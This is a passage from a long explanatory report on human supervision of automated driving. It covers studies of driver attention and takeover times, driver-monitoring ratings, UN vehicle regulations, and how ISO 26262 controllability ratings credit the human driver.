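If these 8,729 situations were a representative, independent sample of the software's dangerous errors, the result would be strong evidence for the human backstop. Finding no misses among them would put the miss rate below about one in 2,900, with 95% confidence.

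However, the sample favours errors that drivers caught, because the researchers selected disengagements and a driver who fails to notice an error usually doesn't disengage Autopilot. Suppose Autopilot misses an obstacle at the edge of the lane while the driver is looking at a phone, and the car passes it with centimetres to spare. Autopilot stays on, so the incident never enters the sample. A collision would have given the researchers a crash to study, but the data contained no crashes.

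Most of the situations were also not sudden. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by the reader Rei on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of them and responded rapidly to something already happening in 4.5%, or about 390 situations. Even if these were independent, a perfect record over 390 trials is compatible with a miss rate as high as 0.8%, four times the 0.2% that the earlier example allowed a driver whose software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles. Catching a sudden error on a road where the car has always done well also takes a different skill from taking over before a junction that Autopilot is known to handle badly.

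In The Drive, Niedermeyer also objects to the choice of drivers. Some were Tesla owners recruited partly through online forums, who may have wanted Autopilot to look good. Others borrowed MIT's cars after passing background checks and receiving more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Niedermeyer admits that a personal dispute with Fridman has affected his view of the work, and he gave Fridman no space to reply.

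The MIT team itself acknowledged several of the limits he lists. Its drivers were technically minded and included no teenagers, their behaviour might change over longer periods, and functional vigilance might not translate into safety. The team also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped, because drivers who had experimented with it knew where it tended to fail.

That suggestion could explain why the MIT result differs from Volvo's. The Tesla drivers had a system that went wrong often enough to teach them when to step in, whereas the Volvo volunteers had just had half an hour of faultless driving. If that explains the difference, the MIT result may not hold for later, better versions of the software, as Koopman's valley of degraded supervision would predict.

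Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that MIT researchers later used data from the same project and found that drivers were noticeably less attentive when Autopilot was on. This could be consistent with the findings of Fridman's team, since drivers may look away more often and still look back in time for the trouble they expect.

### Google's commuters

Google reached a more pessimistic conclusion from its own trial. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) gives a first-hand account, written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent its automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The employees drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the software. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that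 they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

The employees liked the cars, but they didn't watch the road as they had promised. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, a Reuters report published by Arab News, dates the filmed tests to 2013 and quotes Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as calling the results "pretty scary". He said people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

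The company did not say how many employees took part or how often they looked away. The trial also can't provide a miss rate, because the cars may have made no errors for the employees to miss. Astro Teller, who ran Google's research laboratory, said that "the cars performed flawlessly", according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*.

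The trial is still stronger evidence than most anecdotes, because Google abandoned a motorway system it considered nearly finished. It did so partly because drivers were inattentive and partly because it wanted to offer transport to people who cannot drive. Waymo says it considered features to keep drivers engaged, but suspected that getting bored people to pay attention was about as hard as making a car that needs no driver.

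### What drivers learn from reminders

Carmakers that rely on supervising drivers face the problem Google decided to avoid, so their cars need a way to detect inattention. The simplest is a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. It can't distinguish a resting hand from no hand, because neither turns the wheel, and a nudge from a knee registers as a hand. A capacitive sensor detects touch instead. Neither sensor can detect whether the driver is looking at the road, so some cars use a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. The camera can detect a driver who is holding the wheel while reading a message.

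When the car detects a lapse, it usually shows a message first, then adds sounds or vibrations if the driver does not respond. As a last resort, some cars slow down or stop, and some then lock the driver out of the system for a set time or until the next trip.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed how 14 people new to partial automation responded to escalating alerts during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering-wheel torque sensor. Autopilot first showed a message and a flashing blue light, then played short tones, and finally sounded a continuous alarm, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

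The drivers quickly learned to keep the alerts from escalating. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of escalated alerts per mile fell by 64%, but the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points. By the fourth week, drivers were also taking their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

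Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the drop may mostly reflect a change in that driver's behavior.

About half the alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the central screen where the message appeared. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla users, one driver complains that it is hard to show that their hands are on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

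Mueller and colleagues nevertheless think better safeguards might teach drivers better habits, since the drivers learned to do what the car enforced. A track experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, offers some support. When drivers ignored reminders to look at the road, the car then required them to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers were more successful at intervening when a silent failure let the car drift out of its lane.

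Even a well-designed sequence of alerts may be too slow for a driver who is looking away when an error occurs. When alerts escalated in the Tesla study, the silent first stage lasted 13 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 360 metres. The Volvo drivers had three seconds to react after the lead car moved aside. Escalating alerts are better suited to a driver who has stopped watching or fallen asleep. In those cases, slowing the car can make a crash less severe, but a car that slows or stops in a busy lane may be hit from behind.

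### Ratings and rules for driver monitoring

IIHS now rates how well partially automated cars guard against driver inattention. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) gives the first ratings, from March 2024, which cover 14 systems. None was rated good. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, and General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. The other 11, including Ford's BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems, were rated poor.

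To earn a good rating from IIHS, a car must, among other things, monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and give an inattentive driver visual and audible warnings. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller, who led the programme's development, says many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too gently.

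These ratings grade the car's equipment and how it responds to an inattentive driver. They don't measure how many of the software's errors a driver catches, so a developer could not use a good rating as evidence of a low miss rate.

In Europe, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of Level 2 systems, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems. It took effect on 22 September 2024. In January 2026, a working party adopted a draft revision covering overtaking and lane changes without the driver's approval, and asked for the draft to go to its parent body, the UN's world forum on vehicle rules.

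According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the revision would allow these manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, or on the wheel on any type of road. The council, a road safety organisation, considers the change risky. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Norway's delegate welcomed the stronger driver-monitoring provisions but thought the new freedoms might bring these assistance systems too close to automated driving.

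GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also lists an amendment proposed in April 2026. It would let cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel. Another 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would clarify how a car assesses the driver's state and visual engagement.

If drivers may take their hands off the wheel, monitoring them depends more on the camera. The Volvo experiment suggests that allowing hands off the wheel reduces safety little when the danger is an obstacle straight ahead, but it may matter more for other errors. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver holding the wheel may reflexively counter a sudden steering error, and that a hands-on rule may keep drivers from using a phone.

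### Looking at the road and being ready to act

A camera can measure where the driver's head or eyes are pointing, but not whether the driver understands the situation and is ready to act. Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

The Volvo experiment partly tested careful gaze monitoring. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver on video, measured how long they looked away and triggered a reminder after a long glance or repeated glances. Victor and colleagues found that the reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, yet 28% of the drivers still crashed. A better camera would not have helped much in the last few seconds, because nearly all of these drivers were already looking where they should.

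Gaze over a longer period was more informative. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, Tivesten and others examined the half hour before the obstacle appeared. About 70% of the drivers who later crashed had spent little of that time looking at the road ahead. Drivers who kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or who responded slowly to reminders, were also more likely to crash. A monitor that tracked these patterns might identify some of the drivers most likely to miss an error. But drivers might learn to satisfy the monitor without becoming more ready to act, just as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

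Another approach is to have the driver do more of the driving. Some Level 2 systems let drivers add their own steering without switching off the automation, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that people with such systems are more inclined to take an active role. Pipkorn and colleagues think that drivers would also steer more, and trust the car less, if it kept to its lane less precisely.

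Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. A developer who chooses the second option must leave out some of the automation that makes the car relaxing to use, and would still have to measure how many errors drivers miss in that car.

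## How long does a person need to take back control when asked?

A clear request to take over might have helped the Volvo volunteers who watched the road but expected the car to act. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car gets such a request, but may be reading or watching a film when it comes, and usually has only seconds to start driving.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet when a tone sounds. They have to notice the tone, look up, put the tablet down, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and do it well.

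These steps overlap and don't always happen in a safe order. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, participants took control by pressing a key. When the request interrupted another task, 18% to 26% pressed the key before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was monitoring the traffic. When an earlier prompt had told them to start monitoring, fewer than 2.6% pressed the key before looking.

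Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that this input is usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. Takeover time therefore does not include the manoeuvre itself. The time budget is the interval between the request and the point where the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. If a car gives seven seconds' warning of a blocked lane and the driver first brakes after three, four seconds remain to avoid the obstacle.

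### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a fully distracted driver needs in *Take over!* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the participants heard it five seconds before they would have hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half heard it seven seconds before. A separate group drove the same road manually and met the same crash with no warning sound.

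| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with seven seconds spent part of the extra time deciding and still had more left for the manoeuvre. But they drove much more harshly than people who had been driving all along. Peak acceleration from braking and cornering combined shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip. With seven seconds, it was three times as high in the automated group as in the manual group, and it was also higher than among manual drivers who had only five.

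Only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes after being asked to take over looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so nobody hit a car in the blind spot, but a driver could have done so on a real motorway.

Gold and colleagues analysed only 28 of the automated drives and 13 of the manual ones, and the participants were mostly young employees of a carmaker, so the experiment can't establish a safe minimum. It does show that a driver who reacts within three seconds, as most of these did, may still drive badly for the next four seconds.

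Much shorter warnings leave too little time even for a poor manoeuvre. iMotions, a company that sells software for such experiments, describes a study in which drivers were watching a video when the automation handed over control. Few could deal safely with a road hazard two seconds later, but most could when it came after five or eight seconds.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

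Many takeover requests will give drivers less reason to hurry than a crash blocking the lane, for example when the car is approaching its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton studied these unhurried takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). Their 26 participants read a newspaper or monitored the car in a simulator until it prompted them to drive. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the quickest takeover and about 800 metres during the slowest.

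The slowest driver's 25.7 seconds shows how long a person may take when nothing about the request seems urgent. That driver might have been much quicker in an emergency, so the figure is not the time a person needs. Eriksson and Stanton also found that a secondary task made drivers' responses slower and more varied. They criticise designers for working from averages, and Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from emergency studies, could make drivers swerve or brake hard during a routine handover.

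*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. Average times ranged from 0.87 seconds, in a study where participants braked for a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. Much of this range seems to reflect how much time people thought they had.

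Liang and colleagues put the average across 520 such cases at 2.72 seconds. That average doesn't show that a ten-second budget is enough, because a human backstop fails when the slowest drivers run out of time, and takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that their meta-analysis used averages, that individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

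Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five take 12.5. The average is three seconds, but five drivers miss a ten-second deadline. If a better alert saves each of the 95 quick drivers half a second, the average falls to about 2.5 seconds, but the miss rate stays at 5%. To lower the miss rate, the designer has to find out who the five slow drivers are and what they were doing.

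Zhang and colleagues also found that take-over times vary more when the average is longer. A task that slows the typical driver, such as reading on a handheld device, is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

Liang and colleagues report that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, but get worse again if the time budget is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Researchers have recommended budgets of five to 15 seconds. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended budget exceeded the average takeover time by six seconds, a gap more than twice as long as the average takeover itself. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This requires a good prediction, and it won't give the driver enough time if the car detects the problem too late.

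### After the hands return

A driver who has touched the wheel in time may still need much longer to drive normally. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a 2025 Virginia Tech review by Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. The automation disengaged at unpredictable moments, which probably made drivers slower than they would be after a well-timed request.

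*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this later phase stabilisation. It describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake pedal but did nothing else to prevent a collision. Those drivers had taken over by the usual definition. Some researchers have concluded that the car should stop by itself, without issuing a request, in situations where drivers can hardly ever stabilise it in time.

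Hua and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on a takeover time that is safe in every situation. One study they cite found that ten seconds was adequate for a simple road blockage, while another found that it may be too short for people reading or working on a tablet. They suggest that ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding task, but that people may need longer when faced with a sudden obstacle, city traffic or an absorbing task.

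### What the car has to do for ten seconds

Ten seconds is also the figure in UN Regulation No 157, which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. When the UN adopted it in 2020, it covered cars that stayed in their lane at up to 60 km/h. Amendments have since raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The regulation calls a request to intervene a "transition demand". After issuing one, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds to give the driver time to respond. If nobody responds, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. The car must also check throughout the trip that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over, using signs such as eye and head movements. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people slept during Level 3 driving or changed their seating position, so a driver may not be ready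 when asked to take over.

In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. Throughout that distance, the software has to keep the car in its lane, keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead and brake if another driver cuts in. It also has to recognise the end of its operational design domain from at least that far away.

Giving the driver enough notice is easy when a digital map shows where the approved stretch of motorway ends, but much harder when the problem is an object on the road. Suppose the car's sensors first recognise a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. At 60 km/h the car would take 12 seconds to reach it, which leaves time for a full transition demand. At 130 km/h it would take 5.5 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road could still stop the car within about 95 metres, but only if the car starts braking by itself instead of waiting for the driver.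 A Level 3 car at motorway speed therefore has to handle most sudden hazards alone and can hand over only the problems it detects early enough.

A sudden fault in the car leaves even less time. Suppose the steering control fails at 130 km/h while the car is pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane. In 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time, the car travels 98 metres and drifts 1.7 metres sideways, enough to put an ordinary car over the lane line, and many drivers would take longer. The car therefore needs equipment that keeps it under control at least until the driver is ready. Regulation 157 allows a car to start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, without waiting ten seconds, but the car still needs working brakes and steering to carry it out.

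A takeover request is of little use if it comes at the same moment as the danger. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping ability. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Only a driver who was already watching and had begun to steer could have prevented the departure.

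### The Level 3 cars that reached customers

Carmakers have avoided much of this difficulty by limiting Level 3 driving to low speeds. When Hua and colleagues reviewed the market in August 2025, three companies had sold Level 3 systems, all designed for traffic jams on motorways and similar divided highways.

| System | Where and when introduced | Top speed | Time to respond | If the driver does not respond |
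|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Not disclosed | Moves to the outer lane or shoulder where possible and stops |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022; California and Nevada, from 2023 | 60 km/h | 10 seconds | Stops in its lane and calls the emergency services |
| BMW Personal Pilot | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Not stated; probably 10 seconds | Stops in its lane |

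Low speed shortens the distance the car has to cover alone. It also makes stopping in a lane less dangerous, since the surrounding traffic in a jam is slow too.

Hua and colleagues found no public reports of crashes involving Drive Pilot or Personal Pilot in American federal data up to June 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because Drive Pilot was approved in only two states and BMW did not offer Personal Pilot in the country. They conclude that little is known about how safe Level 3 cars are in practice.

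The BMW system also requires many conditions besides a traffic jam. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) lists those in the owner's manual, which include a dry road, a mobile phone signal, a vehicle ahead to follow, enough washer fluid to clean the sensors, and a driver who is not wearing gloves. These restrictions keep the software out of situations it may not handle. But they also mean it can become unavailable at almost any moment, so the driver may have to take over several times in one traffic jam.

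### Confusion about who is driving

Frequent changes can also cause mode confusion if the same car offers both supervised and Level 3 driving. Mode confusion occurs when a driver misunderstands what the automation is doing or can do. The most dangerous case is probably a driver who starts reading because they believe the car is in its Level 3 mode when it is in a Level 2 mode, since nobody is then watching the road. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO looked for the conditions that lead to such misunderstandings. They drove a BMW 740d around Düsseldorf because the car combined ordinary driver assistance, hands-off Level 2 driving and Personal Pilot.

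In one test, Personal Pilot switched on in slow traffic. Within seconds, the vehicles ahead sped away, and the car signaled the driver to take over immediately, without the advance warning described in the manual. He pressed the accelerator to the floor to close the gap, but the car did not speed up. In Level 3 mode, the accelerator works only if the driver is also holding the wheel, and his hands were touching it too lightly for the car to detect them. He drove off only after gripping the wheel firmly.

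The car behaved as Regulation 157 requires. The rule is plausibly meant to prevent a driver from ending the automation by accident, for example by knocking a pedal while reaching for something. In this case, the driver noticed the request, understood that he had to drive and reacted quickly, but the takeover still failed at first. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that a spoken or audible reminder to grip the wheel would have cleared up the confusion.

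On another drive, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took it for an early reminder. Then an alarm and flashing lights signalled that he had to take over immediately. He managed to because he happened to be watching the road. A driver looking at a phone might have missed the first message, or assumed that "soon" meant half a minute.

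The change between the two Level 2 modes was also confusing. The researchers had expected from the manual that hands-off driving would begin automatically, but the car displayed that the mode was ready and switched to it when the driver let go of the wheel. Drivers therefore have to learn that letting go of the wheel starts this mode and that they must grip it firmly to end another.

These were a few incidents in one car model, with test drivers who knew what they were investigating. Other drivers had no trouble leaving Personal Pilot when they did not need to accelerate or brake immediately. The tests can't show how often owners become confused or how often that confusion leads to a crash, and van der Ploeg and colleagues did not estimate the risk. The results do show a weakness in takeover experiments that measure only speed, because a driver can respond within two seconds and do something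 sensible that the car does not accept.

### When the person becomes the driver again

The law also has to set when responsibility passes back to the person. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to control a car while it drives itself. Under the Act, this person is not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as running a red light, but remains responsible for other duties, including making sure the car is insured.

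The immunity does not protect somebody who ignores a transition demand. Once the transition period has ended, the person has a driver's legal responsibilities again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The length of that period therefore affects fairness as well as safety, because if it is too short, a slow but conscientious user may become answerable for a car they are not yet ready to drive. Even a user who takes over on time may need another half minute before they can steer steadily, as the drivers in Merat's experiment did.

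## What do the safety standards let a designer assume about the human?

The Automated Vehicles Act determines who is responsible for a late takeover. Years earlier, engineers have to decide how reliable the car's equipment must be. That depends partly on whether they can count on the driver, for example to hold the car straight if a steering motor malfunctions on a motorway. If they can, they may develop the motor less rigorously, and the car industry has a formal method for deciding how much less.

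The method comes from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, which ISO published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard was developed for conventional cars, which have a human driver and systems such as airbags and stability control.

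### From a hazard to a grade

Engineers first describe what a function is supposed to do, for example keep the car in its lane by turning the steering wheel. They then list the ways it could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt somebody. They rate every dangerous combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in that situation. Germany's car industry association publishes standard values for many situations.
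- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 and reflects how many people could avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could. At C2 at least 90% could, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

The driver in this estimate is an average one, in a suitable condition to drive and with ordinary training.

The sum of the three ratings gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest grade, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. If the sum is 6 or lower, or if any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

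If a lane-keeping motor wrongly turns the wheel at 120 km/h, the car can leave its lane and kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time at motorway speed, so the exposure is E4. Controllability depends on how hard the motor pulls and on who is there to resist it. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Unwanted steering at 120 km/h (S3, E4) | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
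| Weak pull, attentive driver holding the wheel | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Stronger pull, same driver | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Violent pull, same driver | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Weak pull, driver not attending | C3, unless tests show otherwise | 10 | ASIL D |
| Weak pull, empty driver's seat | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

A designer can therefore get a lower grade by fitting a weaker motor. This makes the car safer as long as somebody is holding the wheel, because the motor cannot overpower the driver. If nobody is holding the wheel, the weaker motor can still steer the car out of its lane.

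### What the driver's credit is worth

The grade affects how engineers write requirements, review designs and test them. For electronic hardware, it also sets a target rate for dangerous random faults. Schildbach gives this target as 10 faults per billion hours of operation for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL C and B. The designer of the steering motor can therefore allow ten times as many of these faults if the hazard is rated C1 or C2 instead of C3.

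The earlier crash-rate formula shows when this is reasonable. If no driver can correct the fault, ASIL D hardware allows up to 10 uncorrected faults per billion hours. If 10% of drivers fail to correct it, the limit for C2, ASIL C hardware also allows up to 10. If 1% fail, the limit for C1, ASIL B hardware allows only one. The driver makes up for the less reliable hardware, provided the controllability rating is right.

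Suppose the engineers rated the fault C1, but 30% of drivers (an invented figure) fail to correct it because they had stopped paying attention. The motor still meets its ASIL B hardware target, but that target now allows 30 uncorrected faults per billion hours, thirty times as many as the engineers expected.

The calculation does not work for software, because software doesn't wear out at random. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes an error whenever the right conditions arise. ISO 26262 therefore controls software mainly through the development process. A generous controllability rating leads to less rigorous development, and there is no failure-rate target for software that would reveal the effect.

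Engineers can also lower an ASIL by splitting a requirement between two redundant parts. Each part must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. A driver can't be one of these parts, since ASILs apply to equipment. The controllability rating already accounts for the driver, so the designer should not count the same person again as a redundant part.

### Drivers who are not attending

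The average driver in a suitable condition is a fair description of somebody steering an ordinary car, but a less accurate one of somebody whose Level 2 system has been steering for half an hour. ISO 26262 does require engineers to consider foreseeable misuse of the car, so they can rate "motorway, driver distracted" as a separate situation.

In the IIHS study of Volvo drivers, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on. If such a driver used the system for half of their driving, they would be distracted with it on for about 15% of the car's operating time. ISO 26262 assigns E4 to situations that take up more than 10% of operating time, so the unwanted steering pull would be rated S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. If distraction took up between 1% and 10% of the time, the exposure would be E3 and the grade ASIL C.

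A distracted driver may still be able to control the car. Someone eating a sandwich, for example, may still have a hand on the wheel. The C3 rating is the cautious choice until the developer has tested how distracted drivers respond. The standard warns against lowering the grade by dividing the situation further, such as into distracted drivers on wet motorways at night, until each case looks rare.

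If the driver's seat is empty, there is no driver whose ability to control the car can be estimated. Schildbach concludes that controllability will generally rise to C3 in any car at Level 3 or above, since the person may be unable to control it at all. He mentions blindness, disability and a lack of driver training. These are good reasons for a robotaxi but not for a Level 3 car, whose user has to be able to drive. C3 is usually still right at Level 3, because the user may be reading and a steering fault at 120 km/h leaves less time than a ten-second handover needs.

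Removing the driver also changes what counts as a safe response to a fault. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can switch themselves off. If power steering fails and shuts down, a driver can still turn the heavier wheel, but a driverless car has nobody to do so. Schildbach expected the 2018 edition to address this by treating a system's continued availability as a safety property.

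### Parts that still expect a driver

Many developers add their driving software to a production car, whose brakes, lights and steering already have safety assessments. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that those assessments assumed a competent human driver (*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, a conference paper excerpt on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog). When software replaces the driver, it takes over every duty the carmaker had implicitly assigned to that person.

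If a car's power brake assistance fails, for example, a driver can still stop by pressing the pedal much harder, so the carmaker may have given the failure a favourable controllability rating and developed the part to a lower grade. If a developer then adds driving software that brakes through the same system but cannot apply the extra force, the combination is unsafe, even though the part meets its specification and its safety assessment is correct for the original car.

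Koopman and his co-authors list other things that carmakers have expected drivers to do, including some from their own experience. Drivers are expected to control the car after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery surface, find their way after debris has smashed the windscreen, and stop the car by starlight if the headlights fail at speed.

The developer may not be able to find out what all these assumptions are, because the analysis belongs to the carmaker or its suppliers. Koopman and his co-authors want the developer to obtain or reconstruct the assumptions, then either show that the software can do what the driver would have done or argue for safety another way. If the assumptions aren't available, they recommend that the developer systematically check how each vehicle component could fail and whether the software would react safely.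 The developer should also treat every defect reported on comparable production cars as possible in its own vehicle. Such defects include unwanted acceleration, badly delayed braking and a drivetrain that reports the car as moving forwards when it is reversing.

They add that severity and exposure may also change. A family car might be driven in the dark for a few hours a week, whereas a robotaxi can run all night, so a headlight failure that was a minor concern in the family car may be serious in the robotaxi.

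A developer could avoid the problem by rating every malfunction C3. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, object that this raises development costs and makes parts harder to reuse. They are concerned with suppliers whose parts contribute nothing to the automation. Such a part does the same job and fails in the same ways in a conventional car and an automated one, yet it has to meet stricter requirements in the automated car. Under the present definition, the supplier can either assume that nobody can control the failure or classify the risk by another method and no longer conform to the standard.

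Shah and Ibarra would extend the definition of controllability to cases where no human can intervene, while keeping its underlying principles so that the change introduces no new risks. One way would be to include the car's own ability to respond to a failure. If the driving software can detect that brake assistance has failed and stop the car with a separate braking system, the failure would count as controllable even with nobody aboard.

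This is close to what Koopman and his co-authors ask for, and it would lower costs only where a developer could show that the software can handle the failure. The credit would also have to meet the requirement for independence. If one electrical fault disables both the brake assistance and the driving computer, the software cannot control the failure. And once a supplier relies on the software's response, somebody has to develop that response to a suitable grade, so some of the work would move from the brake supplier to the software developer.

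### Danger without a malfunction

In ISO 26262, a malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended. The software in the overturned-trailer example may be doing what its designers intended, so a car could meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still drive into the trailer. Schildbach says this narrow view of safety did little harm with airbags or stability control, where the intended behaviour was fairly simple, but leaves out a major part of the problem in automated cars.

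Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies by identifying the limits of the car's sensors and software and the conditions that make each limit dangerous, such as low sun or an unusual obstacle. They then improve the design or restrict where it may operate. Afterwards they test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, since nobody can list everything a car may meet on the road. The process doesn't produce an ASIL. The developer has to set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that the car meets it.

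The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which means using the car in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted. Some misuse creates a danger directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city street. Other misuse removes a protection the design needs. A supervising driver who stops watching the road makes a crash more likely when the software overlooks the trailer, even though the driver's inattention did not cause the software's error.

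The developer therefore has to consider how people will behave in the car and what happens when they don't follow the instructions, and can't rely only on a sentence in the owner's manual telling drivers to pay attention. Possible measures include monitoring the driver, making the display clearer, and limiting the system to roads where a missed error does less harm. The Dutch researchers who drove a BMW around Düsseldorf were applying this standard when they looked for ways a driver might misunderstand who was driving.

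Developers can also foresee more with experience. Before Level 2 cars were on sale, a developer might have questioned whether drivers would learn to nudge the wheel just enough to silence a warning. After the month-long Tesla study, developers can no longer dispute that drivers learn to do this.

### Standards for automated driving

More recent standards are written for automated cars. UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman took a leading part in writing it. The standard requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the topics the argument must cover and requires independent assessment, but it doesn't set a driving test for the car to pass.

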